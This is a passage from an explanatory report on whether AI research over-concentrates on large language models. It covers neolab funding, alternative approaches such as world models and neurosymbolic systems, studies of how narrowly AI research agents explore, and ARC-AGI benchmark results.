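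Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million at the start of 2026 and another $1 billion later that year, as Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports. Investors in the second round included Index Ventures, Lux Capital and Nvidia. Core Automation was seeking $500 million to $1 billion.

### Neurosymbolic systems

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, founded Unreasonable Labs with the MIT engineer Markus Buehler. Cao wants an LLM to work with a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose links are the relations between them. An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed after training, but the system could add nodes and links to the graph while it works on a problem. Cao hopes this will let it form concepts that were not in its training data.

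The company raised $13.5 million in March 2026. It says that in one demonstration its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet based on the layered scales of a butterfly's wing. Transformer's journalists gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary LLM, and got designs that looked passable to them, although they are not engineers. Scientists had been publishing papers on similar structures for decades, so the demonstration doesn't establish that the graph was necessary.

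Buehler told the journalist Stephanie Palazzolo that LLMs can't make new scientific discoveries on their own. That claim has become harder to defend, at least for mathematics, since OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems in October 2026. A neurosymbolic system now has to outperform much stronger LLMs than it did when the company started.

### How much money do neolabs have?

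The Economist counted 29 neolabs that had raised $23 billion in two years, as Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (2026). Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and slightly more than half had published code. Their funding averages $11.5 billion a year, about 1.6% of what the four technology companies plan to spend in 2026.

Investors who define neolabs more broadly count more of them. The venture firm Radical Ventures counts more than 40 in *the rise of the neolab*. Another investor, Leonis Capital, counts 119 in a report that Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) reproduces in Chinese.

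| Who counted | Neolabs | Money raised | Period | Yearly average as a share of $730 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 29 | $23 billion | two years | 1.6% |
| Radical Ventures | over 40 | $40 billion | three years | 1.8% |
| Leonis Capital | 119 | $94.3 billion | since 2024 | about 5% |

All these percentages compare an average over several years with the technology companies' highest annual spending so far. By Fitzgerald's figures, the same four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, and $11.5 billion is 4.6% of that. The neolabs also haven't spent all the money they raised, and some of their spending goes to renting computers in the same data centres.

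The comparison is also unfair in the other direction, because data centres serve customers as well as research. If a tenth of the $730 billion paid for research, The Economist's yearly figure of $11.5 billion would equal about 16% of that part. Nobody outside the companies knows the real fraction. Investment in US AI startups is a better comparison because both figures are investments in startups, though some neolabs are outside the United States. US AI startups raised $222 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint, and $11.5 billion is about 5% of that.

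A bigger problem is that many neolabs don't work on alternatives to LLMs. Thinking Machines Lab sells a tool for customising existing models, and Reflection AI is building an open-source model. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has reportedly raised $8 billion, and he has said only that he wants to investigate some promising ideas. The companies that have clearly described a different approach have raised much less:

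| Approach | Company | Money raised, November 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World models | AMI Labs | over $1 billion |
| World models | World Labs | $1 billion |
| World models | Odyssey | $310 million |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | Ineffable Intelligence | over $1 billion |
| Data-efficient training | Flapping Airplanes | $1.18 billion |
| Text diffusion | Inception | $50 million |
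| Neurosymbolic systems | Unreasonable Labs | $13.5 million |

These add up to about $4.6 billion, or 0.6% of the $730 billion. The list is incomplete, so the true share is higher, but reaching even 1.6% would take several more companies the size of AMI Labs.

These percentages can't show whether the field explores enough, because a small share can be almost sufficient when the first few people contribute the most. A billion dollars pays for many small experiments but may not pay for the large ones that world models apparently need.

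### Why would investors pay for research?

Investors usually avoid projects whose results are distant and uncertain, as March's account of exploration would predict. Leonis Capital argues that this is why venture capital moved from science-based companies to software in the 2010s. A software startup could find out within months, for a few million dollars, whether people wanted its product. A company developing a new material or energy source might need several years and hundreds of millions of dollars to learn whether its main idea worked.

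The report says AI models changed this because a laboratory that makes a breakthrough can have paying customers within months. The research is still as uncertain as before. OpenAI and Anthropic had also shown how large the reward could be. This seems a plausible reason for investors to fund exploratory research in AI when they wouldn't in other fields, and it implies they will prefer alternatives that could become products quickly.

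Investors still have to decide what an untested idea is worth. Biotechnology investors face the same difficulty, but they can revalue a company after each in a series of clinical trials, and neolabs have no equivalent. According to the report, investors therefore look at who founded the company, who has agreed to join and who else is investing, so high demand in one round becomes a reason to charge more in the next. Whether a world model improves a lot in a year or not at all might have little effect on the price.

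### Exploration inside frontier labs

Large companies paid for the early development of several of these alternatives. LeCun worked on JEPA at Meta, and Silver built AlphaZero at DeepMind, which concentrated on reinforcement learning before ChatGPT's success made it change direction. When such researchers leave to start neolabs, some exploration moves with them from the large companies, so the total amount of exploration grows by less than the neolabs' funding suggests.

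Jerry Tworek, the founder of Core Automation, says he left OpenAI because this kind of fundamental research was no longer a priority there. He is raising money, which gives him a reason to say that his former employer neglects his idea, but one would also expect a company to give such research less priority while its main method is still producing gains. OpenAI later hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures, according to the publication Transformer. His appointment doesn't show how much computing power he will get. A successor to the transformer could also be used for LLMs, in which case OpenAI would still be exploring within the paradigm.

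World models have wider support. Google DeepMind has a team working on them, Meta hired that team's leader in 2025, and Microsoft is developing models that generate video-game environments. These systems could help train robots or sell games, so companies can justify funding them without believing that LLMs have reached a limit.

Google DeepMind demonstrated an experimental text diffusion model in 2025. Radical Ventures claims in *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs* that big labs are unlikely to pursue text diffusion because their existing approach of generating text piece by piece is so productive. Given DeepMind's model, this is more plausible as a claim about how far big labs will develop the method than about whether they will try it. Inception, founded by Stanford professor Stefano Ermon, is developing the method with $50 million.

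The largest unknown is how frontier labs use their experimental computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, mostly for research and development, and that only a minority of the research computing went into the final training of models it released. The experiments could include a lot of exploration or be nearly all tests of small changes to the next LLM. If a company spent $4 billion a year on experiments and used 5% of it to test replacements for LLMs, that would be $200 million, more than Flapping Airplanes raised in its first round, but at 0.5% it would be only $20 million.

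### Public money and universities

Governments could pay for alternatives that neither investors nor companies want, but their budgets are much smaller. Eastwood reports that US agencies other than the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research in 2021. Google spent as much on DeepMind alone in 2019. In 2023 the US government announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes, or $20 million each. AMI Labs raised about 50 times what each institute gets.

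These figures cover AI research in general, so only part of the money goes to unconventional methods. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a more targeted £42 million programme for new kinds of hardware that could make AI computing a thousand times cheaper. If the hardware lottery held back neural networks, funding new hardware may be a better use of a small budget than funding another model that runs on standard chips. Private investors also fund some hardware. Kindred Ventures, for example, has backed Extropic, which is designing chips suited to world models.

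Neolabs may also weaken universities, where people can work on ideas with no prospect of revenue. Ermon told the Wall Street Journal that he was seeing more turnover than at any time in his decade of teaching, and that it might become harder to train the next generation. Ben Spector interrupted his doctorate at Stanford to start Flapping Airplanes. Louis Castricato left Brown University in his eighth year of studying LLMs to found Overworld, a world-model company, because he thought fundamental LLM research was over and only applications remained. His move fits the cycle that researchers described to Gururaja and colleagues, in which people look for a new method once the obvious work on the old one is done.

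Ahmed suggests an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics organisation, to give academics access to large models. That would let more people do expensive research. The variety of that research would depend on who allocated the computing time, since a committee could easily prefer to build a larger LLM.

### Does this money refute the claim of neglect?

Three quite different alternatives to LLMs each have a company with at least $1 billion in funding, which refutes the claim that nobody will pay to test them. Some of these companies also have very few employees to pay. Anyone who argues that the field neglects world models now has to show that these sums are too small.

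But the money doesn't reach every approach, and founders' reputations seem to matter a great deal. LeCun won the Turing Award, Li is one of the best-known scientists in computer vision, and Silver led the AlphaGo team. Cao and Buehler are less famous, and they raised about a seventy-fifth as much as LeCun. Some of the difference may be because Unreasonable Labs needs less money, since it can use existing LLMs instead of training a large model from scratch.

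Flapping Airplanes is a partial exception. Spector was a 25-year-old student, and the company deliberately recruits newcomers. But Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, had invested, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was an adviser. Little-known researchers may therefore be able to raise money if famous people vouch for them.

Reputation can also attract money to ideas close to the leading method. Dean and three colleagues later left Google to start Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up science by running thousands of AI agents in parallel. It raised $1.2 billion, according to Newmoney's *Discovery Loop*, slightly more than Flapping Airplanes has raised in total. Investors who choose people first will fund whatever those people want to work on, whether or not it is an alternative to large language models.

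Neolabs may also struggle to keep the researchers they hired. Thinking Machines Lab lost two of its founders to OpenAI and a third to Meta within a few months, and large companies have offered individual researchers more than $300 million. Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital expects most neolabs to produce something only incrementally better than what exists. That would disappoint investors who paid for a new leading method, but it wouldn't mean the exploration was a mistake.

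Much of the funding also comes from the boom in LLMs. Palazzolo, in *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI*, identifies Nvidia as the investor behind most neolabs. Nvidia put $800 million into Reflection AI's $2 billion round in 2025, and by October 2026 it was planning to buy the company, according to Zvi's *AI #190*. Nvidia earns its money largely by selling chips to companies that train and run LLMs. If those companies bought fewer chips, Nvidia would have less to invest in neolabs.

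The largest technology companies may well cut their capital spending. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital investments in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion their operations generated, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). In a Bank of America survey that November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large AI spender to announce a cut within six months, according to PYMNTS' *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). The bank itself, however, estimates that spending could rise to as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

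A fall in spending could remove support for alternatives just when the field most needed them. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 25% chance that LLMs disappoint. Neolabs have an 80% chance of keeping their funding if LLMs do well, but only a 20% chance if LLMs disappoint. Their overall chance of keeping it would be 65%, but they would lose it in four out of five cases where LLMs disappointed. The first two AI winters followed this general pattern.

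The money a neolab has already raised gives it some protection. If AMI Labs spent $100 million a year, its first round would last about ten years, though a few large training runs could use it up much sooner. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that Ineffable Intelligence will first have a frontier model in October 2036 and AMI Labs in June 2039, though the range for AMI Labs runs from September 2030 to never. FutureSearch defines a frontier model mainly by its place on a recognised index, so a company could build something valuable for robots much earlier and still not qualify. Even so, 2036 and 2039 are a long way off for investors who need a return. The small group that kept deep learning going before 2012 relied on the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which could wait because it did not need a return.

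## Does AI that does research widen the search or narrow it?

Frontier labs now use AI systems for much of their own research, so what the labs explore depends partly on what these systems try. An AI research agent is an LLM that carries out research steps by itself, such as searching the literature, proposing an idea, writing the code and running the experiment. Agents don't need a permanent job, which removes one reason people choose safe projects. But in the studies so far, they have mostly stayed close to what they were given or to their own first ideas. They may help exploration more by making experiments cheaper than by proposing unusual ideas.

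### How agents' ideas compare with people's

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, sorted papers into 155 research areas in 12 fields. They drew 11,520 sets of five related papers, gave an LLM the titles and abstracts in each set, and asked for a research idea. They used five LLMs and five procedures, ranging from a single request to a tournament in which agents propose, criticise and rank rival hypotheses. They asked for novelty in every procedure and collected 219,655 usable ideas.

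A program then reduced each idea and each human paper to a research question and a method, and converted that text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Breadth is the average distance between all pairs of ideas in a research area:

$$\text{Breadth} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_j\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of ideas and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the embedding of idea $i$, scaled to length 1. If all the ideas were identical, breadth would be zero.

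| Measure | Agents' ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

For breadth, the human papers are the starting papers. For the other two measures, they are later papers that cite at least one starting paper.

In one example, the starting papers were about neural networks for graphs of linked nodes. All five procedures produced proposals to modify or combine the random walks and polynomial formulas from those papers, and three of the procedures gave theirs a name beginning with "Poly".

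Only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% used a method absent from them. The second figure may overstate the amount of exploration, because a method missing from five papers can still be decades old.

### What the scores can miss

Part of the gap in distance comes from the comparison itself. Tang and Yang asked for ideas grounded in the five papers, whereas a human author may cite one of them in passing in a paper about something else. A fairer comparison would give researchers the same abstracts and the same request. The gap was 0.144 for a single request but only 0.027 for Agent Laboratory, a procedure that assigns agents the roles of postdoc and PhD student and instructs them to make each new output very different from the last. So much of the gap may depend on how people set up the agents.

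An embedding also represents what a text is about and doesn't measure how much the idea would change a field. A 2017 summary of the transformer would probably have looked similar to other summaries of machine translation research. An odd combination of two unrelated subjects would look far more novel, even if it had no chance of working.

Breadth is an average, so a few very unusual ideas barely change it. Suppose 1,000 ideas are 0.55 apart on average. If ten of them are replaced with ideas that are 0.9 from everything else, breadth rises only to about 0.557, although those ten may be the ones that matter. The comparison also uses equal numbers of ideas. If agents produce ten times as many ideas as people, they could cover more ground in total despite being more repetitive.

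Tang and Yang also measured how far ideas are from the centre of their area, and again found that agents' ideas were closer together. But the two measures are nearly equivalent. If $m$ is the average of the embeddings in a large set, breadth is about $1-\lVert m\rVert^2$ and the average distance from the centre is $1-\lVert m\rVert$, so a set that scores lower on one must score lower on the other. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain, because the gaps in distance for the 12 fields run from 0.037 to 0.088, which can't average to the reported overall gap of 0.088. In computer science the gaps were 0.032 for breadth and 0.069 for distance, but the areas studied included subjects such as error-correcting codes as well as AI.

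Four of the five LLMs were open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, which are probably much weaker than the models frontier labs use for research. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the five, produced the narrowest ideas, scoring 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers. This gives no evidence that better models will produce a broader range of ideas, but the result comes from only 2,400 attempts based on papers from a single year.

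### What agents do when they can run experiments

Nobody tested the ideas in that study. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that implements an LLM's ideas in code, runs the experiments and returns the results to the LLM. The two tasks were to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible and to improve a reinforcement learning procedure that teaches a model to solve math problems.

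| Task | Starting method | Best from agents | Best from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to train the language model | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Accuracy on mathematical problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |

In the first round every idea was new. After that, half the ideas were variants of earlier successes and half had to be completely different. The researchers then gradually increased the share of variants. All the LLMs suggested many changes to the algorithms as well as changes to settings such as the learning rate.

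The winning solutions made useful improvements to existing methods, but neither was a new approach to AI. For mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the procedure worked better without two of its standard components, then tuned the settings precisely. For language, Claude Opus 4.5 combined several changes to the network's design, tuned the settings, and averaged the model's parameters from different points in training. A new approach would also have been hard to find, because each language experiment had only 25 minutes of training to beat a well-developed transformer. The human record came from a public leaderboard, while the agents had only ten rounds, so the large gap in training time partly reflects how much longer people had worked on the task.

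Si and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an LLM on the results of its own ideas. Its average idea improved but its best idea did not, because it converged on a few simple ones. We'd expect this if training rewards the average. Suppose one kind of idea always gives a 5% gain, while another gives a 50% gain one time in 20 and otherwise nothing. The first has the higher average, 5% against 2.5%. But a lab that tries 100 ideas of the second kind and keeps the best has a 99% chance of a 50% gain. March thought organisations that learn from experience drift towards exploitation, and this single model drifted the same way.

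Agents can also get stuck without any further training. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one optimisation problem. The final scores ranged from about 68 to 100, and the gaps persisted after a lot more computing. An LLM compared the programs and found that each run mostly kept refining one kind of solution, which the researchers call an "idea basin".

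Their remedy is to stop the agent at intervals and start four copies with its files but not its conversation history. The copies work separately for a while, and the best one continues. Across 13 tasks, this method's average rescaled score was 0.78. With the same total budget, a single long run scored 0.47 and the best of four shorter independent runs scored 0.54. On the 11 tasks that were cheaper to run, clearing the conversation without making copies raised the score from 0.45 to 0.55. An agent's earlier reasoning therefore seems to be part of what holds it back, even when its earlier work is useful.

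Most of these tasks were puzzles or engineering problems. The one closest to AI research was designing a very small image classifier. On that task, the new method scored 0.572 and the best of four independent runs scored 0.560, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Starting again several times provided most of the benefit.

Developers can therefore choose, at least to some extent, how widely agents search. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that tracks research ideas separately from the code that implements them, so that it can deliberately spread its effort across ideas. In the paper's theoretical analysis, breadth helps more when only a few of many plausible directions are any good. This condition probably holds when looking for a replacement for LLMs, but not when tuning the next LLM.

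### When scientists work to the AI

AI could also change which projects human scientists choose. Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, models an AI that perfectly answers questions lying between two known results, if those results are close enough together, but can't help with questions beyond them. For example, if researchers know the best training settings for models with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, such an AI might work out the settings for 3 billion but not for a trillion.

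Questions lie along a line in the model, and people's estimates become less reliable further from a known answer. A scientist chooses how far beyond existing knowledge to go, which is the project's novelty, $d$. Without AI, an answer at that distance is worth

$$V(d) = d - \frac{d^2}{6q}$$

where $q$ is the amount of uncertainty people will accept before they prefer not to act. The second term is the value lost because people have to guess at the answers in between. If the AI can bridge a gap of length $X$ and the scientist stays within it, there is no guessing and the answer is worth $d$.

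Suppose $q = 1$ and research costs almost nothing. Without AI the best distance is 3, where the answer is worth 1.5.

| Gap the AI can bridge | Distance the scientist chooses | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

The scientist ignores a weak AI, chooses a less novel project to suit a moderate one, and chooses a more novel project when the AI is strong. The less novel project is still worth more to the people who use the answer now. But Gans finds that a planner who cares about later research would keep to a more novel project in some cases where the scientist has already switched to a less novel one. If research is expensive enough, AI never reduces novelty.

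The model doesn't establish which row describes today's AI. It also assumes that the people who use research have AI and the scientists don't, so it leaves out any help AI gives scientists with experiments. Because all questions lie on one line, a scientist can move further along it but can't switch to a different way of asking questions. The model is therefore more informative about how ambitious projects are within a paradigm than about whether anyone looks for another one.

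### Cheaper failures

The main reason to expect more exploration is that less time is lost on a failed trial when agents run it. In the bandit example, a researcher who spent a year on an untried method needed 17 more years to make up the expected loss. If agents can run the same trial in a month, she needs only 17 more months, so even someone on a five-year contract should try it. A field can also try more long shots. If each project has a 1-in-200 chance of success, as in the earlier example, running 1,000 instead of 100 cuts the chance that all of them fail from 61% to less than 1%.

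Some evidence suggests that scientists have become more adventurous since LLMs spread. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2022, 30.4% of them published in a field new to them. In 2025, 35.5% did, which was 23% above the earlier trend. The average Rao-Stirling diversity of each scientist's own papers rose from 0.176 to 0.199. Senior scientists moved further from their previous work, while junior ones hardly changed, which fits the idea that career pressure limits exploration even when the tools improve.

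The team also estimated from word choice how much of each paper an LLM had helped to write, and compared heavy and light users who were similar in career stage, field, type of country and output. Heavy users already worked in more fields before 2023, and the gap widened afterwards. LLMs may have helped them explore, but adventurous people may also be quicker to adopt LLMs, and the study can't separate the two explanations. It also included only people with at least three papers in its main database from 2023 to 2025, which favours those who were productive in those years and so had more chances to enter a new field. The increase remained after the team adjusted for the number of papers, but I would not rely on its exact size.

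Scientists can each explore more while their research becomes more alike. If ten specialists in different subjects all adopt the same popular method, each has entered a new field, but their papers now have more in common. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes a study of 41 million papers which found that scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower.

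The same problem could reduce the benefit of cheap experiments in AI. If the 1,000 long shots are variations on 20 ideas, and all the variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success is only about 10%. Using several LLMs helps a little. In Tang and Yang's study, ideas from different LLMs were 0.570 apart on average, but human papers were further apart.

Agents also save more labour than computing power. Suppose a small test takes $10,000 of researchers' time and $1,000 of computing, and agents cut the labour cost by 90%. The total falls from $11,000 to $2,000. A large test that takes $100,000 of researchers' time and $10 million of computing becomes less than 1% cheaper. Agents would then make it much easier to explore ideas that work on a small scale, but would do little for methods that need an expensive training run. They might even make those methods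 harder to test, because a lab whose agents keep finding promising small changes to its leading model has more competing uses for its chips.

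## Is the concentration on one paradigm a mistake?

People who agree that AI research concentrates on LLMs can disagree about whether it should, because they expect different things from LLMs. Much of the dispute is about whether LLMs can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. But someone sure that LLMs will never reach AGI could still defend the concentration if LLMs are useful enough in the meantime, or if labs could quickly switch to another approach once progress stopped.

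### What the sceptics claim

Before Yann LeCun left Meta, he said "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", as Transformer reports. He doesn't object to deep learning, but he thinks a system also has to act and learn from what happens, which an LLM doesn't do when it learns to predict text. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, goes further and expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else.

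In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research with much bigger computers. He said companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, whereas nobody can promise what a team of researchers will come up with. He complained that everyone therefore started doing the same thing, and that there are now more companies than ideas. His account is close to the first three premises of the argument about concentration. Sutskever helped to build the paradigm, but he also runs a neolab that benefits if investors believe him.

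Sutskever's technical complaint is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are like the first. Driving shows the same gap. Florida required one of Transformer's journalists to complete 50 supervised hours before getting a licence, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 100,000 times as many, plus billions in simulation. Sutskever is wary of this comparison because evolution may have prepared people's eyes and reflexes for driving. He considers mathematics and coding better evidence, since our ancestors did neither and people still learn them from few examples.

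According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. That makes his view harder to test, because steadily rising benchmark scores don't count against it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%.

Others want AI research to be more diverse whatever happens to LLMs. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* gives creativity, inclusiveness and resilience as reasons to preserve a range of methods. David Jensen, quoted by the Computing Community Consortium (2025), overstates the case when he says that every advance in AI came from exploring ideas that didn't fit the dominant paradigm. Expert systems grew out of symbolic AI, and the transformer came from a large company already committed to deep learning.

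### The AAAI survey

The sceptics often cite a survey that accompanied a report on the future of AI research by AAAI (2025), in which 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the report panel's own reasons for doubt: poor long-term planning, an inability to keep learning, and the lack of a structured memory of past events.

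Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about 20% were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only slightly over 55% chose reasoning. If about as many answered the question on AGI, the 76% represents roughly 200 people out of 260. The margin of sampling error would then be about five percentage points, but who chose to respond is a larger source of uncertainty. Of the respondents, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. A survey of frontier-lab employees would probably find less support for symbolic AI, and perhaps more confidence in scaling. Lab employees have seen unreleased results, but they also have a financial interest in the answer.

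The question's wording is also ambiguous. zohaibahd's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* takes it to mean adding computing power and data to current models. But "current AI approaches" could also include reinforcement learning, tools and whatever else labs were already trying. The report came out in March 2025, when reasoning models were only months old, so respondents may have had different systems in mind.

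Even taken at face value, the 76% doesn't show that the field has misallocated its effort, because the question was about AGI, and LLMs have many other uses. But if most researchers doubt that scaling leads to AGI, they can't all be working on LLMs because they think it does. Usefulness, career safety and habit become more likely reasons, at least for the university researchers who make up most of the sample.

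### The case for staying with LLMs

The simplest defence of the concentration is that LLMs keep getting better. Epoch AI's index rose about 14 points a year up to mid-2026, with no sign of levelling off. Transformer reports that most leading AI researchers expect more data and compute to keep making models more powerful in the near future, and that there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working.

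A second defence is that a field learns more when its members share a method and can build on each other's results. In the AI Magazine article *Transformative research focus considered harmful*, Cooper and Licato (2022) apply Kuhn's essential tension to AI. They describe three kinds of ordinary work that prepare the way for large changes: explaining anomalies in earlier results, applying a standard solution to a new problem, and patiently collecting data. Darwin, for instance, used geologists' established methods of dating rock to date fossils.

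Cooper and Licato think funders discourage incremental work. The US National Science Foundation asks reviewers whether each proposal is potentially transformative, and one DARPA notice excluded research that mainly produces "evolutionary improvements". Reviewers are also bad at recognising transformative ideas in advance, and even the people who have those ideas often don't recognise them. In a survey of 72 highly cited ecologists, only four said they had realised at the proposal stage that their work would be transformative.

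Reviewers can demand novelty even though there is evidence that they penalise unfamiliar ideas. If they do both, the safest project is a small improvement with an impressive name. Cooper and Licato see this in research on cognitive architectures (computer models of the whole human mind), where researchers routinely give each slight variation a catchy new name and it is hard to tell how the variations are related.

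The article makes a stronger case for working on an approach in depth than for concentrating on LLMs. Cooper and Licato want funders to support decades of incremental work on cognitive architectures, a minority approach. They also want to keep current funding for transformative research, in separate programmes. They point out that a better theory can perform worse at first. Copernicus's simple model of the solar system needed stubborn supporters because it was less accurate than the old one, which astronomers had been adjusting for centuries. This supports letting several groups work in depth on different methods.

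High returns from LLMs don't make alternatives expensive to explore either. Suppose a developer permanently moves 5% of its training compute to other methods. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, its LLMs reach any given level of compute later by

$$\frac{\ln(1/0.95)}{\ln 4.1} \times 365 \approx 13 \text{ days}$$

The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that the reducible loss at any date would be about 0.9% higher. If the developer also moved 5% of its experiments, its LLM methods might improve up to 5% more slowly, which would add up to 18 days of delay each year. Moving its best researchers could do more harm. A company in a close race may not want to lose even 13 days, but delays of this size matter little to the field as a whole. So although the continued progress of LLMs is a good reason not to abandon them, it is a weak reason to spend almost nothing on alternatives.

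### What happened on ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to test what he thought deep learning lacked. Each task shows pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No task requires language or specialist knowledge, and every task is different, so memorising answers shouldn't help.

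For several years, results on the benchmark supported the sceptics. The winner of the 2020 competition scored 20% by searching through possible programs. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers then scaled up basic LLMs more than 10,000-fold by early 2024, but the best score only reached about 34%. If the 10,000 refers to training compute, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that the reducible loss fell by about 80%. Models therefore got much better at predicting text without getting much better at these puzzles.

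The score jumped when systems began to adapt while working on a task. Some searched for a program or a chain of reasoning that fitted the examples, and others briefly trained the network on them. Every top team in the 2024 competition used a method of this kind, and the winner scored 53.5%. A preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, then scored 76% at an estimated $200 a task and 88% at an estimated $20,000. The cost soon fell, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.0% for $1.88 a task.

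Chollet and colleagues had meanwhile made a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks often combine several interacting rules. In one, the test-taker must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and put each one into a hole of the same shape. People succeeded in 75% of their attempts. On 14 May 2025 the best AI systems scored 3.0%, and Chollet and colleagues considered scores below 5% mostly noise. In September 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model scored 95.0%.

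A rise from 3% to 95% in 16 months could come from gradual improvement, even though it looks like the sudden arrival of a new ability. Suppose each task takes five steps, and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right half the time solves $0.5^5$, or about 3%, of the tasks. One that gets each step right 99% of the time solves about 95%.

| Version | Early score | Later score | Time between |
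|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 20% (2020) | 88% (late 2024) | over four years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% (September 2026) | 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | six months |

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the third version, which tests AI agents in interactive environments. The two scores in the table come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Both runs used the same network, so this part of the difference came from the software around it.

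The table can reasonably be read in two ways. Defenders of LLMs can point out that models catch up with each new version of the test faster, while sceptics can reply that a system that generalised as people do would not start near zero each time. Developers may also be training for the test. Four major labs have begun to report ARC-AGI scores when they release models, and Sutskever says researchers sometimes design training tasks with benchmarks in mind. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns of new forms of overfitting and concludes that AI reasoning still depends on how much relevant knowledge a model has. A model's score when a new kind of puzzle comes out is better evidence of general ability than its score a year later.

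### Did LLMs win, or did they absorb the alternatives?

Systems built on LLMs have apparently solved ARC-AGI-2, contrary to any prediction in May 2025 that they never would. But Chollet and colleagues made a narrower claim, that progress required more than scaling up the earlier kind of deep learning. They were right about the first version of ARC-AGI, where scaling alone achieved little and the large gains came when developers added search and reinforcement learning.

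Both additions came from research that was not mainly about language models. Reinforcement learning was DeepMind's original speciality, and it seemed to have lost when ChatGPT succeeded. LLM developers now use it on tasks whose answers a program can check, and Transformer credits this training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. Sutskever said that, judging by online posts, some developers already use more compute for reinforcement learning than for training models to predict text. LLM developers adopted the technique but not David Silver's larger aim of doing without human data.

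Neglecting other methods does less harm than it would if they had to replace LLMs to be useful, because their good ideas can become part of LLMs. But developers could absorb reinforcement learning only because other people had worked on it for decades. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described one of its main algorithms in the 1980s. If nearly everyone works on LLMs now, there may be fewer such ideas to absorb in 20 years. A funder who judges an alternative only by whether it replaced the leading method will also underestimate what exploration achieved.

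Reinforcement learning was easy to add to the established paradigm because it works with existing networks and chips. The success of reasoning models is therefore weak evidence about how a method without that advantage would perform.

### How soon might a successor arrive?

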